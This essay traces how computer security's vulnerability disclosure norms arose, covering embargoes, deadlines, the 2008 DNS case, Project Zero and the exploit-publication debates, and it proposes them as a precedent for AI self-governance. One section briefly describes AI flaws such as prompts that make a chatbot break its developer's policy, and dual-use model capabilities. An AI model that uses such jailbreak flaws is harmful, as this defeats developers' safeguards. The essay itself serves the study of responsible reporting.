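# Computer security's vulnerability disclosure norms as a precedent for self-governance in AI

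## How a software flaw is reported, fixed and published

Vulnerability disclosure is the practice of telling others about a vulnerability, a weakness in software or hardware that someone can use to break its security. Nearly every large program contains vulnerabilities, and the company that wrote it finds only some of them. Academics, consultants, system administrators and enthusiasts outside the company find many of the rest. Each has to decide whom to tell, how much to tell and when.

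Over about thirty years, security researchers and software companies settled on shared norms for reporting, fixing and publishing software flaws. No one licenses the researchers or governs the field, so the norms are a natural example of self-governance, in which a field's practitioners and companies make and enforce their own rules without a legal duty to do so. Some researchers now want to apply the same norms to artificial intelligence.

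### From discovery to installation

Suppose a mail program used by thousands of companies contains a vulnerability that a programmer introduced by accident, perhaps years ago. The danger begins when somebody notices it. If that person is a criminal, users can lose their mail before anyone else knows there is a problem. If the finder (the person who discovers a vulnerability) is honest, users are still at risk, because someone else may have found it first. Security people use the term rediscovery for when a second party independently finds a vulnerability that someone else already knows. Shepherd (2003), in *How do we define Responsible Disclosure?*, describes a 2002 case in which a security firm found a flaw in the Apache web server, and attackers had been using it for more than four months by the time a patch came out.

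The finder reports the vulnerability privately to the vendor, the company that makes the product, or to the maintainers, the people who look after an open-source project. A useful report lets them reproduce the problem. It often includes a proof of concept, an exploit (code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability) written to show that the vulnerability is real, so the report endangers users if it reaches the wrong people. Those who know of the vulnerability agree to keep it secret for a period called the embargo. According to CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, a leak becomes more likely with more parties and a longer embargo.

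CERT/CC, at Carnegie Mellon University, is a coordinator, a third party that passes reports between finders and vendors and helps decide when to publish the flaw. Finders turn to a coordinator when a vendor does not answer or when the same flaw affects many companies' products. Finders also have reason to fear how vendors will react at this stage, so CERT/CC advises vendors not to treat them with suspicion or hostility.

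The vendor checks the report, ranks it against its other work, and writes and tests a patch, a change to the software that removes the vulnerability. Meanwhile, users are exposed without knowing it. A bad patch can leave them worse off than a late one. Shepherd mentions a vulnerability in Sun's Solaris operating system for which vendors released faulty patches and had to recall them.

The vendor then releases the patch with an advisory, and the finder and coordinator usually publish their own. Administrators learn from these advisories that they need to install the patch, but attackers also learn where to look for the flaw. Even when an advisory gives few details, attackers can take the patch apart to see what it changed.

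An advisory normally carries a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier, which comes from a public catalogue that gives each vulnerability one number, made up of a year and a serial number. People in different organisations can use the number to tell that they are dealing with the same flaw, though it doesn't measure severity. CVE-2008-1447, for instance, affected products from dozens of companies. Microsoft dealt with it in bulletin MS08-037 and CERT/CC in note VU#800113. CERT/CC's *Multiple DNS implementations vulnerable to cache poisoning* (2008) reproduces notices from Hewlett-Packard and the network firm BlueCat that carry the CVE number. The nonprofit Internet Systems Consortium used the same number to head its own notice, *CVE-2008-1447* (2008), so an administrator with products from all of these organisations can search for one string.

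A patch protects a system only once it is installed. A company that runs its software as an online service can often install the patch quickly for most customers, while a cheap internet-connected device may have to be physically replaced, as CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) points out. Other machines depend on their owners to act, and many owners do not. In 2001 a series of worms (programs that copy themselves from machine to machine) spread widely through software flaws. Shepherd notes that patches for some of these flaws had been available for as much as a year. He borrows a seven-stage life cycle from the researchers William Arbaugh, William Fithen and John McHugh, in which a vulnerability dies only when the number of vulnerable systems becomes insignificant. Before then, it usually goes through a stage they call scripting, in which someone automates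 the attack so that people with no particular skill can launch it.

### Silence, full disclosure and coordinated disclosure

A finder can also keep quiet about the flaw. This benefits the vendor, who avoids bad press and has no reason to hurry. Attackers who did not know of the flaw do not learn of it, but any who did know can exploit it while nobody is defending against it, and users can't protect themselves or demand a fix. It is hard to say how often silence works because, as CERT/CC observes in *Disclosure Choices*, these vulnerabilities are by definition hidden from view.

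Full disclosure means publishing all details of a vulnerability at once, whether or not a patch exists. Jeremy Rauch, a founder of the security site SecurityFocus, argued for it in *Full Disclosure* in 1999. He said that the person who reports a flaw is often not the first to find it, and that exploits may circulate for months or even years before the vendor learns of it. Privately reported flaws also tend to become known before a patch is released. On this view, users are better off knowing about a flaw they cannot yet patch, since they can at least switch off the affected service or watch for attacks. Supporters also say that public embarrassment makes vendors work faster.

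Once a flaw is published, users are exposed to everyone, including attackers who could never have found it themselves. Rauch admitted this, but pointed to a recent flaw in Microsoft's web server. Somebody had published an exploit for it, and although millions of machines were vulnerable, relatively few were attacked. This is weak evidence, because one flaw that attackers mostly ignored is a poor guide to the next, and Rauch himself conceded that it is difficult to know what would have happened without publication.

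In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, earlier called responsible disclosure, the finder tells the vendor about a flaw privately and publishes the details once a patch is available or an agreed time has passed. This gives the vendor time to work but leaves users unaware of the flaw in the meantime. If all goes well, attackers who had not already found the flaw learn the details only when a patch is ready. The disclosure deadline, the date on which the finder will publish even if the vendor has not fixed the flaw, puts pressure on the vendor to fix it. Shepherd complained that without mandatory publication, a vendor could postpone disclosure indefinitely. Under Google Project Zero's current *90+30 policy*, a vendor has 90 days to produce a patch, or seven if attackers are already exploiting the flaw.

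Much of the disagreement between the two camps is about how often hostile parties rediscover a flaw during the embargo. Waiting does users very little harm if this is rare, but if it is common, the embargo mainly withholds information from defenders, and Rauch's argument has merit.

### Dan Kaminsky's DNS flaw of 2008

In early 2008, the security researcher Dan Kaminsky was looking for a better way to stream video when he found a flaw in the domain name system (DNS), which translates website names into the numeric addresses of the machines that host them. The flaw, later catalogued as CVE-2008-1447, could let an attacker send people to false websites or intercept their email. It lay in the design of DNS itself, so it affected software from many vendors, and none of them could fix it alone.

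Kaminsky telephoned Paul Vixie, president of the Internet Systems Consortium, which maintains the most widely used DNS software. Vixie was convinced in less than a minute and asked him never to repeat what he had said over an unsecured mobile phone, according to MIT Technology Review's *The Flaw at the Heart of the Internet* (2008). *Responsible Disclosure* (Faber, 2008) dates CERT/CC's first contact to 19 March. On 31 March a group of experts, 16 according to ADTmag's *Massive Patch Coming for DNS Vulnerability* (2008), met at Microsoft's campus near Seattle. They included engineers from the main vendors and people from the US government, and some had flown in without knowing what the bug was.

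They chose a stopgap that was fairly easy to install and would mask the exact nature of the flaw. They also agreed that everyone would release it on the same day, because one company's patch would have given attackers a clue to the flaw in the others' products.

CERT/CC then contacted roughly 150 vendors in two rounds. The first message gave no details and only asked which vendors made their own DNS software. The second gave the technical details and the timetable. Hewlett-Packard and Fujitsu heard on 21 April, Cisco on 1 May, Apple on 5 May, and Gentoo, a Linux project, not until 6 June. A few large internet providers, including Comcast, received patches early.

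On 8 July, fourteen weeks after the March meeting, more than 80 vendors took part in the joint release. The flaw had stayed secret until then. Kaminsky held a press conference, withheld the details, and asked other researchers not to speculate in public for 30 days. He would explain the flaw on 6 August at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas.

The details of the flaw stayed secret for 13 more days. Several researchers suspected a publicity stunt. Administrators complained that they could not weigh the risk of altering a central system against a danger that nobody would describe. The patch also did not work properly behind certain corporate firewalls. Kaminsky called two of the doubters, Thomas Ptacek of the firm Matasano Security and Dino Dai Zovi, and won both over. *Dan Kaminsky Reveals DNS Flaw At Black Hat* (Claburn, 2008) reports that another researcher, Pieter de Boer, had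 already found the flaw on his own, 51 hours after the announcement; his discovery became public only in August.

On 21 July Halvar Flake, a German researcher who thought silence was more harmful, posted his guess at the flaw and invited corrections. A detailed explanation then appeared on Matasano's site. The firm quickly took it down, but copies had already spread. Route Fifty (2008) quoted Ptacek's apology: "We dropped the ball here." Kaminsky told everyone to stay late and patch that day.

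Exploits appeared on 23 July in Metasploit, a public collection of sample attacks for testing. Real attacks had been confirmed by 30 July. In one of the early attacks, an AT&T server was altered so that people trying to reach Google got a fake page with advertisements.

Estimates of how many users had patched by then vary. Of the servers whose operators ran a test on Kaminsky's site, 85 percent were vulnerable on 8 and 9 July and just over half on 25 July. Those operators were worried enough to run a test, so the share of other servers still vulnerable was probably higher. Faber, who measured traffic instead, found that 62 percent of the servers he watched were vulnerable at the start. That share fell by about 10 points in the first week and 8 points a week after that, and a quarter of the servers were still vulnerable when patching petered out after a month. Kaminsky said at Black Hat that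 30 to 40 percent of the internet's name servers were still open to attack.

Faber concluded that responsible disclosure had worked. He came from the institution that coordinated it, so his judgment calls for some caution, but his dates support much of it. The long period of secrecy did no visible damage. Most of the machines that were ever patched were patched within a month, about the interval the group had planned, and the leak brought attacks forward to a time when many users had not finished patching. De Boer's discovery counts against Faber's conclusion. Once the announcement had pointed people towards DNS, De Boer, a capable outsider, needed only 51 hours to find the rest, and users were lucky that he kept it to himself.

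Nobody had the authority to order 80 vendors to act together, or the job of making sure that they did. MIT Technology Review asked what would have happened if Kaminsky had lacked his connections in the field, or had not cared to fix the flaw. The penalties were also informal. Matasano's punishment in July 2008 was embarrassment in front of its peers. Shepherd had written five years earlier that, without laws against irresponsible disclosure, public blacklisting might be the only deterrent. This case shows self-governance at close to its best, but the state helped. Government staff attended the March meeting, and US-CERT, part of the Department of Homeland Security, helped to spread the warning.

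### Three things that people disclose in AI

In AI, "disclosure" can mean revealing a flaw in an AI system, a harmful capability that a research result or model gives to others, or a vulnerability that an AI finds in other people's software. Different people can remedy the problem in each case.

An AI flaw is behaviour by an AI system that breaks the system's stated or implied policy on safety, security or other harm, whether or not it is a security vulnerability. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, use a very similar definition for a shared reporting system they modelled on coordinated disclosure and built. Suppose a user finds a prompt that makes a developer's chatbot give instructions the developer's policy forbids. The developer runs the model and can try to correct it, much as the vendor of the mail program would. But some flaws of this kind affect many developers' models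 at once, and Longpre and colleagues found that recipients do not pass reports on by default, so the finder has to notify each developer separately.

Sometimes there is no obvious developer to notify. CERT/CC once published a note on a weakness in every classifier (a program that sorts its inputs into categories) trained by gradient descent, a standard training method. It then had to ask whom to coordinate with, because the method's inventors had no deployed product to fix and outsiders cannot easily tell which products rely on the method.

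A capability is something a model can do for anyone with access to it. Suppose a laboratory trains a model that can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. The work is dual-use, meaning it can help or harm, since the same knowledge helps people design vaccines. The model has no bug to remove, and the weakness it exposes is in human bodies, which no vendor can patch. The laboratory can decline to release the model, but once others have copies, protection is up to health authorities and vaccine makers, who could do little with 90 days' private notice.

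The established disclosure process fits much better when an AI finds a vulnerability in someone else's software. If a model finds a hole in an open-source library, the company running the model is only the finder, and the library's maintainers can fix the hole just as they could if a person had reported it. The pace may change, however. CPO Magazine describes government advice on disclosure policies arriving as organisations prepare for attackers who use AI to discover vulnerabilities at "machine speed".

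A single model can raise both of the last two problems. Maintainers can patch the vulnerabilities it finds one by one, but they have no say in who gets to use its capability to find them. The model's developer does have a say, at least until someone else builds a model that is as good.

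## How disclosure rules arose without a licence or a governing body

Finders, vendors and coordinators had spent twenty years arguing over the customs that the DNS vendors followed in July 2008. The terms at any given time depended on who had leverage over whom, and a finder's strongest leverage was the ability to publish.

### CERT/CC's silence and the Bugtraq list

CERT/CC opened in November 1988, the month the Morris worm disrupted much of the early internet. Most of CERT/CC's funding came from the US government. People reported vulnerabilities to its staff, who checked each report, alerted the vendor and published the details once a fix was ready.

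Because CERT/CC waited for a fix before publishing, a vendor could avoid publication by never writing one. Schneier (2001), in his security newsletter *Crypto-Gram*, wrote that many vulnerabilities stayed unfixed for years, and that some vendors threatened or smeared researchers who went public. Finders had given away their information, CERT/CC had agreed to wait, and customers did not know about the flaws, so nobody was left who could press the vendor. Schneier strongly favoured full disclosure, but CERT/CC's later change of policy suggests that its staff came to see the same problem.

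On 5 November 1993 Scott Chasin started Bugtraq, a public mailing list on which anyone could describe a vulnerability in full. Goerzen and Coleman, in *From subversives to CEOs*, trace how the list turned some hackers into respectable "security researchers". At first it had no moderator, so no intermediary could cut a report down to a vague advisory. The first post in the archive discussed a recent CERT/CC advisory, and a mathematician at the University of Florida thanked the writer for giving him what he needed "without a bunch of legal noise". Chasin began moderating the list in June 1995 because it had filled with chatter. Moderation later also helped keep out credit card numbers and exploits with hidden malicious code.

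Finders could now pressure a vendor without anyone's permission. Computer magazines reported what appeared on the list, and the vendor had to explain itself to its customers. Opponents thought this was close to extortion.

Microsoft faced the most criticism from hackers. In March 1997 the programmer Jeremy Allison released a tool that exposed a weakness in how Windows NT protected passwords, and Microsoft replied that it was not a security flaw. That summer, hackers attacked the company's products at one conference after another. Microsoft staff then met three of the loudest critics for a quiet dinner in Las Vegas. One of them, Peiter Zatko, said he nearly walked out after seven minutes. By 2002, Bill Gates had declared security the company's highest priority, and Microsoft was hiring people from the hacker scene.

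Goerzen and Coleman give the hackers' campaign much of the credit for this, but they drew on interviews with its participants, and Microsoft had other reasons to change by then. Worms had spread through its products in 2001, and analysts at Gartner had advised customers to abandon its web server. The campaign probably helped, but it took five years to have much effect on the world's largest software company.

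Russ Cooper, a security consultant, ran an offshoot of Bugtraq for Windows flaws and published a disclosure policy for it in July 1999. *Software Vulnerabilities* (Cencini, Yu and Chan, 2005) describes how the policy worked. Cooper first reproduced the flaw himself, and the vendor then had 48 hours, not counting the weekend, to confirm it and 14 days to fix it. But the finder could demand publication at any point, because Cooper had no way to bind finders to his terms and knew that those who disliked them could post the flaw somewhere else.

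### The first deadlines

Vendors complained that finders had never given them a chance, or had broken an "unwritten" standard of advance notice. On 12 June 2000 a researcher who used the name rain forest puppy responded by writing a standard down. He announced in *RFPolicy for vulnerability disclosure* (rain forest puppy, 2000) that he would follow it in all his future disclosures, and that everyone else could do whatever they liked.

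Rain forest puppy (2000) announced the second version that October in *RFPolicy v2.0*, having received more than 400 suggestions. It was more flexible about deadlines but stricter about communication. *Full Disclosure Policy (RFPolicy) v2.0* gave the vendor five working days, by the finder's calendar, to answer the finder's first email, and then required an update at least every five working days. A vendor that kept in touch could expect as much time as it reasonably needed, but if it went quiet, the finder could publish. Rain forest puppy pointed out to vendors who wanted more than five days that they were technically owed nothing.

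In return, he asked vendors to credit the finder in their advisories, and a vendor that didn't could expect worse treatment next time. He strongly discouraged payment, because asking for money while holding a damaging secret can look like extortion.

Anyone could copy or alter the policy, and a finder could adopt it by linking to it in the first email to a vendor. The vendor then knew the terms, though it had never agreed to them.

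CERT/CC also set itself a deadline. From 9 October 2000, it would publish every vulnerability 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed (CERT/CC, 2000). It would publish sooner if attackers were already using the flaw, and later if the fix required a change to a standard or to the core of an operating system. It would not distribute exploits.

CERT/CC's staff explained that they no longer kept unfixed flaws quiet because finders who saw no responsible way to get a flaw published often felt they had to go public themselves to "coerce" the vendor. Bugtraq had given finders an alternative, so CERT/CC had to offer them a publication date to keep receiving their reports, and that date put pressure on vendors.

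The exceptions mattered in practice. In October 2001 a group at the University of Oulu in Finland found flaws in SNMP, a protocol for managing network equipment, and decided not to publish them because they affected so many products. CERT/CC took over the coordination. Schneier wrote in *Crypto-Gram* the next year that CERT/CC blamed the long delay that followed on the number of vendors. He also disliked that CERT/CC told paying subscribers about a flaw at once while everybody else waited 45 days.

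Some finders wanted no waiting period. Bernstein (2001), a cryptographer who also wrote mail software, argued in an online discussion that immediate publication with a working exploit "punishes the programmer for his bad code". On this view, programmers who expect no warning will write code more carefully. But immediate publication also punishes the users, who did not write the code.

### Who decides when time is up

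In October 2001 Microsoft tried to change how vulnerabilities were disclosed. Scott Culp, who ran its security response centre, published *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (Culp, 2001), which listed five worms that had done billions of dollars of damage over the previous year. He blamed other security people for giving the worms' authors "blueprints for building these weapons". He wanted anyone who found a vulnerability to tell the vendor, wait for the patch and then publish without exploit code. The following month he announced a coalition of companies to put this into practice, and Microsoft proposed a 30-day period of secrecy.

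The trade press criticised Microsoft, and eWeek's *Killing the Messenger* compared the company's security team to people who blame others for their own mistakes. Culp had likened publishing flaws to shouting "Fire" in a crowded cinema, and Schneier answered that there really was a fire.

Culp and Schneier agreed on more than it seemed. Schneier also wanted finders to warn the vendor first, and he called distributing easy-to-use attack tools irresponsible and possibly criminal. They disagreed about what should happen when the patch did not come. Culp wanted the finder to keep waiting, while Schneier wanted the finder to tell the vendor at the start that publication was a few weeks away, and then to publish on schedule. Most of the policies that followed can be read as different answers to this question.

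In February 2002 Steven Christey of MITRE, the nonprofit that runs the CVE catalogue, and Chris Wysopal of the security firm @stake tried to set rules for disclosure through the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets the internet's technical standards. In their draft, they proposed that the vendor acknowledge a report within seven days, send updates every seven days and try to fix the flaw within 30 days. The vendor could then ask the finder to hold back the details for up to 30 more days while users patched.

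The draft expired after six months and never became a standard. Morgenstern and Parker, who ran a small security company and supported the draft, wrote in *The Realities of Disclosure* (2002) that it was "only tepidly received". They blamed the lack of any consensus among computing communities that hardly spoke to one another.

Vendors then wrote rules of their own. In September 2002 Microsoft, Oracle, Symantec, @stake and others formed the Organization for Internet Safety (OIS). Its members held that "the industry should self-regulate" and opposed any federal law on disclosure. Cencini and colleagues were surprised that the group had invited neither researchers nor users to join. The National Infrastructure Advisory Council (NIAC), which advised the US president, also published a set of recommendations. Cencini and colleagues compare six policies from these years:

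| Policy | Time the vendor has to reply | When the flaw becomes public |
|---|---|---|
| NTBugtraq (Cooper), July 1999 | 48 hours, weekends excluded | When a fix is ready, or whenever the finder insists |
| RFPolicy, June 2000 | 5 working days, on the finder's calendar | With the fix, or earlier if the vendor goes quiet |
| CERT/CC, October 2000 | None stated | 45 days after the report, with or without a fix |
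| Christey and Wysopal, February 2002 | 7 days | On a date the parties arrange together |
| NIAC, January 2004 | 7 business days, on the vendor's calendar | When the finder judges best, without needless risk to users |
| OIS, September 2004 | 7 calendar days | Only after a remedy exists |

It is fairly easy to guess who wrote each policy from its terms. The finder's policy counted working days on the finder's calendar, and the vendors' group's policy allowed nothing to be released before there was a remedy. But by 2004 every policy in the table had the finder or a coordinator tell the vendor first, and both policies that followed the failed draft also had its seven-day period.

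Finders also felt pressure. In 2002 the security firm ISS drew public criticism for its handling of several flaws, including the Apache and Solaris cases mentioned earlier, and responded by publishing its own policy. Shepherd noted that the policy let ISS tell its paying subscribers about a flaw one day after it told the vendor. Those subscribers could presumably include criminals. A firm that sells security advice depends on its reputation, so other people in the field could hurt it by complaining. Complaints would have had much less effect on an anonymous hacker.

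Shepherd wrote in 2003, after almost a decade of debate, that there was still no formal standard that everyone accepted and someone enforced.

### The dispute over the word "responsible"

By then both camps were using the phrase "responsible disclosure". Morgenstern and Parker complained that corporate publicists had applied it to what was really limited disclosure. Companies that signed Microsoft's agreement could not discuss their findings for 30 days, and Morgenstern and Parker thought the information tended to vanish after that. They wanted to keep the phrase for the approach in Christey and Wysopal's draft, which let a finder go public if the vendor ignored the warning.

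The argument over the term "responsible disclosure" mattered because the term settled, in the vendor's favour, the question that Culp and Schneier had left open. If waiting for the patch is "responsible", a finder who publishes after months of silence from the vendor is irresponsible by definition. The term implied no matching criticism of the vendor, even though the vendor had introduced the flaw and failed to act on the report.

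In 2010 Microsoft replaced the term "responsible disclosure" with "coordinated vulnerability disclosure". The new term describes what the parties do without implying which of them has behaved well. It became standard, though not everywhere. The British security firm MDSec, for example, still calls its rules a *Responsible Disclosure Policy*.

In the 2010s the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published two voluntary standards, ISO/IEC 29147 on receiving reports and publishing advisories and ISO/IEC 30111 on how a vendor should investigate and fix a flaw internally. By then the field had worked out most of the practice they describe.

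### Money

Despite RFPolicy's objection to payment, the Zero Day Initiative, now part of the security company Trend Micro, has bought vulnerabilities from finders since 2005 and reported them to the vendors. TechTarget's *Zero Day Initiative launches new bug disclosure timelines* (2022) reports that the Initiative usually gave vendors 120 days to deal with a flaw. If it could not reach a vendor, it could publish 15 business days after its first attempt. By 2022, more than 10,000 flaws handled by the programme had been patched.

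This arrangement avoids the appearance of extortion because the vendor whose product has the flaw pays nothing. It also lets the finder take the money and leave pressing the vendor to a company that has done it thousands of times.

In a bug bounty, the vendor pays the finder directly. Goerzen and Coleman think the pressure of full disclosure helped prompt the first experiments with bounties, since companies wanted to prevent more embarrassing posts. Firms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd now run these programmes for vendors. A bounty gives finders a reason besides good will to report privately. It also gives the vendor some leverage, since the vendor sets the conditions of payment and can make silence one of them.

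### What a report and a deadline do

A software company has a general duty, moral if not always legal, to keep its products safe, but general duties are easy to neglect. Any large program has undiscovered flaws, and no outsider can say which of them the company should have fixed by now or which employees should have fixed them.

A private report makes the duty specific, because a named company now knows about a particular flaw and the finder has the email to prove it. If the report sets a deadline, anyone can check afterwards whether the company met it. The finder needs no official power to enforce the deadline. Publishing the flaw is enough, provided that the finder is free to publish, which some vendors have used legal threats to prevent, and that the vendor minds the consequences. A company with large corporate customers usually does mind, but a manufacturer of cheap unbranded cameras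 may not, and then a deadline has very little effect.

If the vendor has no patch by day 90, publishing the flaw will mostly hurt people who use the product, and it can't recover the 90 days. A finder who cared only about this flaw might well extend the deadline, but that would teach the next vendor that deadlines can be moved. The threat to publish therefore works best for someone who reports many flaws and expects to report many more, since each publication makes the next one less likely to be needed. Vendors know that a person who finds one flaw in a lifetime has less reason to carry out the threat.

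Economists have studied how long vendors should get to release a patch before a flaw becomes public. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) treats a disclosure policy as a choice of this "protected period". The length of the period affects both how fast the vendor works and how good the patch is. A body like CERT/CC can therefore influence vendors by choosing the deadline, without any authority over them.

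A toy model, much simpler than theirs, shows why a vendor left to itself tends to be slow. Suppose that patching a flaw in *t* days costs the vendor *a/t*, so faster patches cost more, and that users lose *b* for each day they wait. The total cost to society is *a/t + bt*, which is lowest when *t* = √(*a/b*). But the vendor bears only a share *s* of its users' losses, perhaps through lost sales, so it minimises *a/t + sbt* and chooses *t* = √(*a/(sb)*). This is always later, because *s* is less than one.

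Take *a* = 8100, *b* = 1 and *s* = 1/4. These numbers are purely illustrative and do not come from any data.

| Patch arrives on | Cost of patching | Users' losses | Cost to society | Cost to the vendor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 45 | 180 | 45 | 225 | 191.25 |
| Day 90 | 90 | 90 | 180 | 112.5 |
| Day 180 | 45 | 180 | 225 | 90 |

A patch on day 90 is best for society, but the vendor would rather wait until day 180. Patching on day 90 instead costs the vendor an extra 22.5. If a finder threatens to publish on day 90, the vendor will meet the deadline only if it expects publication of an unpatched flaw to cost it more than 22.5. If it expects publication to cost only 20, it will still patch on day 180. Users are then worse off than if the finder had said nothing, because attackers have the details for three months before the patch.

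Shorter deadlines are not always better, either. With these numbers, society is equally well off with a patch on day 45 or day 180, and the finder would need a threat worth more than 101.25 to get the earlier one. CERT/CC's staff had a similar concern in 2000 when they refused to go below 45 days, which they thought was already hard for a large organisation to meet.

Legal liability could also close the gap. If the vendor had to pay for all of its users' losses, *s* would equal one and the vendor would choose day 90 without the finder's threat. Schneier made essentially this argument in 2001. He wanted ordinary product liability law to cover software, and he defended full disclosure as the only way to motivate vendors until it did.

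The model leaves out a good deal, including that a real finder does not know *a* or *b* and that both vary enormously between a typing mistake in a web browser and a design fault in a processor. A fixed number of days for every flaw is a crude compromise, but it prevents case-by-case arguments over the deadline.

### Project Zero's 90 days

Google's Project Zero, a team of researchers who look for serious flaws in widely used software, has applied a fixed disclosure deadline more consistently than anyone else. When it began work in 2014, it gave vendors 90 days to fix a flaw before it published the details. In 2015, after discussions with vendors, it added a 14-day grace period for those who were nearly finished. Willis's *Policy and Disclosure: 2020 Edition*, written for the team, reports that it had made only two exceptions in five years and gave Google's own products no special treatment.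 It also says that the team hurried vendors because it regularly found that attackers had already discovered and used the same flaws.

He reported that vendors now fixed 97.7% of the vulnerabilities in the team's reports within the deadline. He recalled that some fixes had taken more than six months around 2014.

This is the best-known evidence that deadlines work, and it deserves some weight. Project Zero publishes on schedule and almost never makes exceptions, as the theory requires, and vendors responded as the theory predicts. But the figure is the team's count of its own reports and doesn't describe the whole field. Project Zero picks its targets, and many of them are products of large companies with full-time security staff. Its researchers have time to write reports that an engineer can act on at once, and because Google backs them, vendors can't ignore or easily intimidate them. A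 student who reports a flaw to a small manufacturer has none of these advantages.

The figure also does not show how much of the improvement the deadline caused. Other pressures, including bug bounties, were pushing vendors to speed up in those years, and nobody gave the same vendors a comparable set of flaws without a deadline. The 2014 baseline is only that "some issues" took six months, which is not an average that can be compared with 97.7%.

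The team's later experiments are informative because one of them failed. Until 2020, the team could publish the details of a vulnerability as soon as the vendor released a fix. For vulnerabilities reported from 1 January 2020, it waited the full 90 days in every case. If a vendor released a patch on day 20, its users would have 70 days to install it before attackers could read the details. The team hoped this extra time would encourage vendors to release patches sooner.

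Willis (2021) conceded that the team had seen no significant shift in how long patches took. Vendors also kept complaining that the details came out before most users had patched. The pandemic made it a poor year for a trial, and some vendors may already have been working as fast as they could. Still, the result fits the idea that vendors respond far more to the prospect of publication without a patch than to a modest reward for finishing early.

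The 2021 policy gave vendors most of what they had asked for. A vendor still had 90 days, but if it met the deadline, the team would hold back the technical details for 30 days after the fix. The seven-day deadline for flaws already under attack now came with the same 30-day delay and a possible three-day extension. Willis admitted that this was a slight step back from rapid publication, and said that the team meant to shorten both the 90-day and 30-day periods. He thought they would probably be 84 and 28 days in 2022, partly because multiples of seven keep deadlines from falling on weekends, but they are still 90 and 30 days in the current policy.

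Meeting a deadline also shows only that a patch exists. Willis wrote in 2020 that vendors had too often been "papering over the cracks", fixing the exact case reported but not its cause, and he worried that his team's emphasis on speed might make this worse. In 2022 Dustin Childs, the Zero Day Initiative's communications manager, made the same complaint about a different sample of flaws. He described "a disturbing trend of lower patch quality", which meant that the Initiative was paying for some flaws more than once. The Initiative cut its deadline for flaws left behind by a failed patch to between 30 and 90 days, depending on severity. Vendors can therefore be punctual and still do a good deal of bad repair work, which the 97.7% figure does not measure.

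The 90-day disclosure deadline spread though nobody was required to adopt it. The *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (2019) of modzero, a small security firm, sets a 90-day deadline, extended if it falls on a Swiss or German public holiday, and allows immediate publication if the vendor ignores repeated messages for 14 days. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Templates for Reporters* lets an organisation assemble a policy from ready-made clauses, set its own number of days, and choose "must" or "should" for each clause.

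Policies copied in this way are more likely to keep the 90-day deadline than the threat to publish when it passes. MDSec's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* also gives 90 days, but as a guideline. If the vendor sends regular updates and the two sides can agree on a timetable, MDSec will wait for a fix before publishing. This is close to the arrangement that drove finders away from CERT/CC in 1993.

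## Publishing exploit code

A disclosure deadline sets when a finder will publish, but not how much detail to include. An advisory can name the product, describe the danger and point to the patch without explaining how to attack. If the finder includes proof-of-concept exploit code, administrators can test their servers with it, but criminals can also use it to break in. Exploit code is the most clearly dual-use work that security researchers produce, and they have argued about publishing it for more than thirty years.

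### What publication gives defenders and attackers

Many finders published exploits because vendors did not believe them. According to TechTarget's *Metasploit Review*, many software companies in the early 2000s denied that reported flaws existed or played down their seriousness. A working exploit can settle such a dispute, but the finder can send it to the vendor privately, so vendors' disbelief is a better reason to write an exploit than to publish it.

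Customers, however, don't receive exploits privately. The British researcher David Litchfield told TechTarget that testing a system's security without exploits is like repairing an engine without tools. Marc Maiffret of the security firm eEye said that technical detail lets customers check that a patch works. Companies also need it to update their intrusion detection systems, which scan network traffic for signs of known attacks.

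Sean Hernan, who led CERT/CC's vulnerability team, thought defenders didn't need exploit code. "You don't need to destroy your own system to find out if it's vulnerable," he told Lyman (2001), in *Full Disclosure: How Much Security Info Is Too Much?* An administrator can often find out by checking a program's version number. But only a trial attack shows whether the company's other defences would stop an intruder.

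Supporters also hope that a public exploit will frighten people into patching. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, made this case in CyberScoop's *GitHub removes researcher's Exchange Server exploit, sparking industry debate*. Other analysts replied that some small organisations don't have the resources to patch quickly.

Perhaps the most common defence of publishing exploit code is that attackers already have it. Maiffret (2001), in *RE: Can we afford full disclosure of security holes?*, wrote that most of the hackers his firm knew had automated tools for finding a flaw from its patch. On this view, withholding an exploit keeps it only from defenders.

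Attackers who can reverse-engineer a patch don't need a published exploit, but many others could never write their own. Pete Lindstrom, an analyst at Spire Security, granted that any single organisation can use published exploits to reduce its own risk. But he thought they still raised the overall risk, because attackers can strike before most organisations have patched.

Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, set out a model of attackers that makes this disagreement more precise. In slightly simplified notation, an attacker can try *k* machines. A fraction *n* of all machines have the flaw, and their owners have patched a fraction *p* of those, so each attempt succeeds with probability *n*(1 − *p*). If a captured machine is worth *v* and each attempt costs *c*, attacking pays only when

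*C* < *k*(*vn*(1 − *p*) − *c*)

where *C* is the cost of writing or obtaining an exploit. Publication lowers *C*, and lowers it most for people who could not have written the exploit themselves.

In a made-up example, an attacker can try 10,000 machines at almost no cost per attempt, 2 percent of them have the flaw, and each captured machine is worth $1. Before anyone patches, the attack brings in $200. If writing the exploit takes $150 worth of work, attacking stops being profitable once a quarter of the vulnerable machines have patches. If adapting a published exploit takes only $10 worth of work, attacking stays profitable until 95 percent have them.

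Publication may also make owners patch sooner, which raises *p* and makes attacks less profitable. The net effect on users then depends on whether owners react faster than attackers. Arora and colleagues concluded that theory could not settle this.

### SATAN

In early 1995 Dan Farmer, a security specialist at Silicon Graphics, and the Dutch programmer Wietse Venema announced that they would give away a program called SATAN (Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks). It could remotely scan any computer on the internet and list its security holes. A few similar tools existed, but companies mostly sold them to corporate and government administrators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer World Expects Devil of a Time With Satan Program* (1995).

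Mike Higgins, who chaired the steering committee of an association of 43 security response teams, compared the release to "handing a gun to a 12-year-old". He and others asked Farmer to give the program only to a few people who would use it responsibly. Farmer refused. He expected that "a great number of systems will get hammered", and he thought nothing less would make administrators close holes they had left open out of ignorance or laziness.

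Silicon Graphics came under considerable pressure to discipline him and fired him, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Author of Satan Computer Program Fired*. Losing his job did not stop him. Restricting the program might not have worked by then anyway, because the hacker Kevin Mitnick had already stolen an early copy.

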